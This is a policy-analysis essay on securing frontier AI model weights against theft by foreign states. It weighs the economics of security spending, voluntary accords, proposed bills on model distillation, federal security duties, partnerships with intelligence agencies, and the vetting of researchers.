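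If a stolen model had discovered a way to break encryption in common use, the thief could start decrypting its archive of recorded messages at once, and would have good reason to keep quiet so that nobody replaced the encryption. China would also learn which of its own systems were vulnerable, and could repair them before American spies could exploit them much.

The damage depends on how soon China would have found the method anyway. If Chinese models are seven months behind and would find it when they caught up, the theft brings the break forward by seven months and, by the formula above, exposes at most seven more months of messages. Finishing the migration in 2030 instead of 2035 protects up to five years of messages, more than eight times as much. On these assumptions, a government that cared only about its communications would do better to spend its next dollar on migration than on guarding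 the model.

That conclusion is weaker if the discovery depended on luck, or on more computing power than Chinese laboratories have. China might then need four years to find the method by itself, and the theft would do almost as much damage as the slow migration. Nobody can estimate well how long China would need without knowing what the companies found. In either case, keeping the model secret gives the government time, but that time will protect messages only if agencies use it to change their encryption.

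Faster migration to new encryption would do little to stop the kind of spying that has worked so far. Salt Typhoon could collect ordinary calls at the phone companies, and there is no public evidence that the hackers who got into House e-mail, the CIA's system or the FBI's database broke strong encryption. Anyone who controls an official's phone can read a message once the phone has decrypted it, however it was encrypted in transit. As encryption improves, spies will have more reason to attack phones and computers directly. A stolen model that is good at hacking would be as useful for those attacks in 2035 as it would be today, unless defenders have fixed the flaws first.

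## Who should be made responsible for security

If Chinese spies copied a frontier model, its developer would still have the model, its customers and most of its revenue. Much of the damage would fall on the companies and government agencies that the spies used their copy to attack. This is the main argument against letting AI companies decide how much to spend on security. Lawmakers could instead require them by law to protect their models, as Neuberger wants, or the intelligence agencies could help them or even guard the models directly.

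### Who pays and who loses

An externality is a cost that someone's decision imposes on outsiders. A company that ignores such costs will spend less on prevention than would be best for the country. Suppose extra security would cost a laboratory $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 15% to 5%. The table shows the savings for several hypothetical losses.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from one theft | Expected loss avoided each year |
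|---|---|---|
| The company | $2 billion | $200 million |
| The rest of the country | $8 billion | $800 million |
| Total | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The company would refuse to spend $500 million to save $200 million, even though the country as a whole would gain a net $500 million.

The size of this gap depends on what the thief does with the model. A Chinese company that distils Claude and sells the result takes customers from Anthropic, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop it. An intelligence agency that stole the weights to use for hacking would keep the theft secret, and Anthropic might never lose a customer. The market is therefore likely to fail much more badly against state theft of weights than against distillation.

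The evidence that companies spend too little on security is weaker than the theoretical case. Anthropic admits that its defences would not stop a determined state, but that may be because nobody yet knows how to stop one at a bearable cost. SL3 is a better test, because RAND thinks a company can put the necessary controls in place within a year. If the Financial Times' sources are right that two of the richest AI companies are still at or just below SL3, the main reason is probably not that they lack money or technology.

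Even if companies spend too little on security, a regulator might make them spend too much, because it would not be harmed by slower research. Alternatively, the public could pay for the benefits it receives. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $300 million a year would persuade the company to act and save the rest of the country $800 million. However, the company would have an incentive to exaggerate its costs, and many voters would dislike subsidising such rich companies.

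### Companies by their own choice

The Trump administration has mostly left security to the companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 promoted AI in cyber defence but rejected the idea that security requires a new licensing regime, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no fines for ignoring it.

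A company knows its own systems better than a regulator does, and can close a security gap without waiting for a rule. The main weakness of the voluntary approach is that the company can also relax a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic, for example, didn't need anyone's permission to exclude more kinds of insider from the threats it promised to stop.

The government's part in this approach is mainly to supply information. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office sent a memorandum known as NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). It accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the memorandum made four commitments:

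- to tell American companies who is trying to distil their models, and how
- to help the companies coordinate their defences
- to develop good practice with them
- to explore ways of holding the foreign culprits accountable

NSTM-4 imposed no duties on the laboratories and no penalties on the accused. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, the think tank where Rosen works, argued that the government should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The agencies' advisory of 8 September, which named six Chinese companies, did keep part of the promise to share information.

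Coordination between the companies has been harder. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the law was limiting what the companies told each other about distillation. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges, such as sharing the signatures of fraudulent account networks, would probably be legal, but a cautious company lawyer would still want to examine each one. The government has addressed a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress enacted a similar protection the following year.

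Senators have tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to this year's defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A narrow exemption seems sensible, because a laboratory that bans a network of fake accounts may only drive the network to a competitor. A broad one could let companies agree on matters that have little to do with security, such as prices.

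Congress could also give companies a voluntary common standard. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on 22 October, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, work with industry on ways to detect and prevent distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but would have no deadline for developing them. Laboratories might therefore wait years for the standards even if the bill passed quickly.

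Outsiders can also ask companies about their security. On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to five companies about access to their model weights. A company does not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, but it does have to answer a committee's subpoena, and Democrats will control both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the party and its allies plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. That inquiry could easily include questions about weights, though a company could reasonably ask to answer some of them in private.

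### Punishing the copiers

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would punish foreign companies that copy American models but place no security duties on the laboratories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the fake accounts behind them. It would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. The president could choose whether to freeze the attackers' American assets. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if the copying stopped. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy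 group, supports the bill partly because Chinese companies get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training their own.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the version of the bill that its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed in June, defines an attack broadly. Getting around access controls counts as an attack, as does using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid training another model on the answers. Breaking those terms need not involve deception. Any foreign company that carries out an attack can be an "entity of concern", so a London start-up that broke OpenAI's terms could be put on a federal blacklist, while an American company that did the same could not. xAI, an American company, has admitted training on OpenAI's output.

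Critics object that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and often change. They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, according to the Taiwanese article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the list, which is reasonable after the apparent mistakes in the September advisory. However, the June text would forbid the Commerce Department to publish a laboratory's confidential information without the laboratory's permission, and much of the evidence is likely to be confidential.

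The bill would do little about stolen weights. Its opening statement mentions them, but its definition of an attack refers to querying a model, so it would probably not cover a hacker who copied the weights directly. The bill therefore concentrates on copying through queries, which laboratories already have the strongest commercial reason to prevent.

Huizenga filed the June text as an amendment to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December congressional leaders approved three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for the final defence package. H.R. 8283 was not one of the three.

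### A legal duty to protect the weights

State laws already impose some duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models and to follow what they publish, but each company chooses its own level of protection. The law treats a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, which a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might never do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies heavily on companies' published policies.

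In June Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter federal rules. The rules would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to protect their weights and training systems against outsiders and insiders, and regularly test their defences with simulated attacks. They would also have to tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them, and report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

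The proposal calls for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but does not name a RAND level or a class of attacker, so it is unclear how strong the defences would have to be. Anthropic suggests fines for companies that skip evaluations, fail to publish a safety policy or do not report incidents, but does not list weak security as an offence. A company that described its poor defences honestly might therefore escape a fine. It could also avoid reporting thefts by not looking hard for them. Tests by outsiders would help with both problems, and Anthropic supports trials of tests run by government agencies, alone or with the companies.

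Lawmakers could instead require a specific security level. Requiring SL3 would not stop a professional state operation, and no company could meet SL5 today. Lawmakers could start with SL3 and set a later date for SL4, giving laboratories time to order hardware and prepare buildings. A common deadline would also reduce companies' fear that tightening security will make them fall behind their American competitors.

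Congress has not agreed on such a law. Lau and colleagues report that in November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes. Anthropic also wants states to keep their powers unless Congress passes a law at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal.

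The government can also impose security duties when it buys AI. Matheny recommended using defence contracts for this in 2023, and Congress took a similar approach in the defence act of December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the relevant section, which requires the Pentagon to write security rules for companies that develop or host AI for it. The rules must cover theft by insiders and outsiders, and they apply to model weights, source code and training methods. The strictest rules, for the models most attractive to skilled attackers, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which partly answers the worry that a security regulator would ignore them.

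This is probably the closest thing to a federal duty to protect weights from foreign states, but it covers only systems that the Pentagon acquires. A laboratory's best unreleased model, which may be the one most worth stealing, might not be covered. Progress may also be slow. Congress wanted the rules to build on existing programmes, including a cybersecurity certification for defence contractors, but the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that certification in July, four months before it was due to begin.

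### Intelligence agencies as partners or guards

A laboratory cannot easily find out which of its employees a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit, or which software flaws that service is using, but American agencies sometimes can. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) suggests that the agencies share intelligence about threats, take part in simulated attacks, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres. It also suggests that they support security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone", which would address part of the market failure directly.

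These are only suggestions, so an agency that did little more than send companies an occasional bulletin could claim to have followed them. The partnerships also depend on companies wanting help, and a company that spends too little on security may not want an agency to look closely.

The agencies have had breaches of their own, most recently at the CIA and the FBI. The CIA system held unclassified data, so its breach shows little about how well the NSA protects top-secret networks or how good its advice to laboratories would be. The breach is stronger evidence that information laboratories give the agencies could be stolen. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could request detailed documentation of a company's defences. If it kept such documents from five companies on one ordinary government network, a single breach could expose the weaknesses of all five. Officials could reduce this danger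 by reading the most sensitive documents at the companies' offices.

Threat intelligence is the easiest kind of help for a laboratory to accept, because the information goes from the agency to the laboratory. An agency could warn a laboratory about a hacking group without learning anything about the laboratory's models.

A bigger difficulty is that the agencies want to use the models as well as protect them. The June memorandum tells them to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay", and to set up exchanges of models between agencies. Each extra copy of the weights gives attackers another target. The White House also wants to prevent companies from disabling any AI system on which the military depends, and tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. After the Commerce Department's order in June led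 Anthropic to switch off two models, a laboratory might reasonably hesitate to let the government into its networks.

Aschenbrenner goes beyond advice and proposes something close to a government project. Government guards would have legal powers and experience that no company has. But their presence would also give officials much more control over a technology that businesses and allies rely on, and would make the laboratory look more like a weapons programme to Beijing. A sensible compromise would have agencies protect the few facilities that hold the most dangerous models, while companies keep control of the research and the products.

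### Vetting and foreign-born researchers

Vetting is one of the most valuable services the agencies could offer, because a company cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with foreign spies.

Chinese nationals have the most to fear from strict vetting. They make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so requiring clearances for all researchers would exclude most foreign researchers. Chinese-born researchers who have become US citizens could apply, but might wait longer if they had close relatives in China.

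Even a good background check will flag many innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 150 are Chinese nationals and two are spies. If a check catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag one or two spies and about 50 innocent people. The laboratory would lose about 5% of its researchers if it dismissed everyone flagged, and 15% if it banned all Chinese nationals. The ban would also miss any spy of another nationality, whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit with bribes.

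A laboratory can avoid most of this harm by vetting people according to their access. If only 50 of the 1,000 researchers need to handle the weights, the same check would wrongly flag two or three of them. At the same 15% share, a ban on Chinese nationals in those jobs would affect seven or eight people instead of 150. Vetting by access works less well for algorithmic insights, because many more researchers need to know them. A laboratory would also have to vet its contractors, who can be as dangerous as employees if they have the wrong access.

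A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing on Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's files about three years after he joined. A system that flagged uploads of confidential files by any employee, wherever they were born, could have caught him early.

Excluding Chinese researchers could also help China directly. If a fifth of the 150 Chinese nationals in the example went to work for Chinese laboratories, those 30 people would take years of experience with them. They could use much of what they had learned without copying any files.
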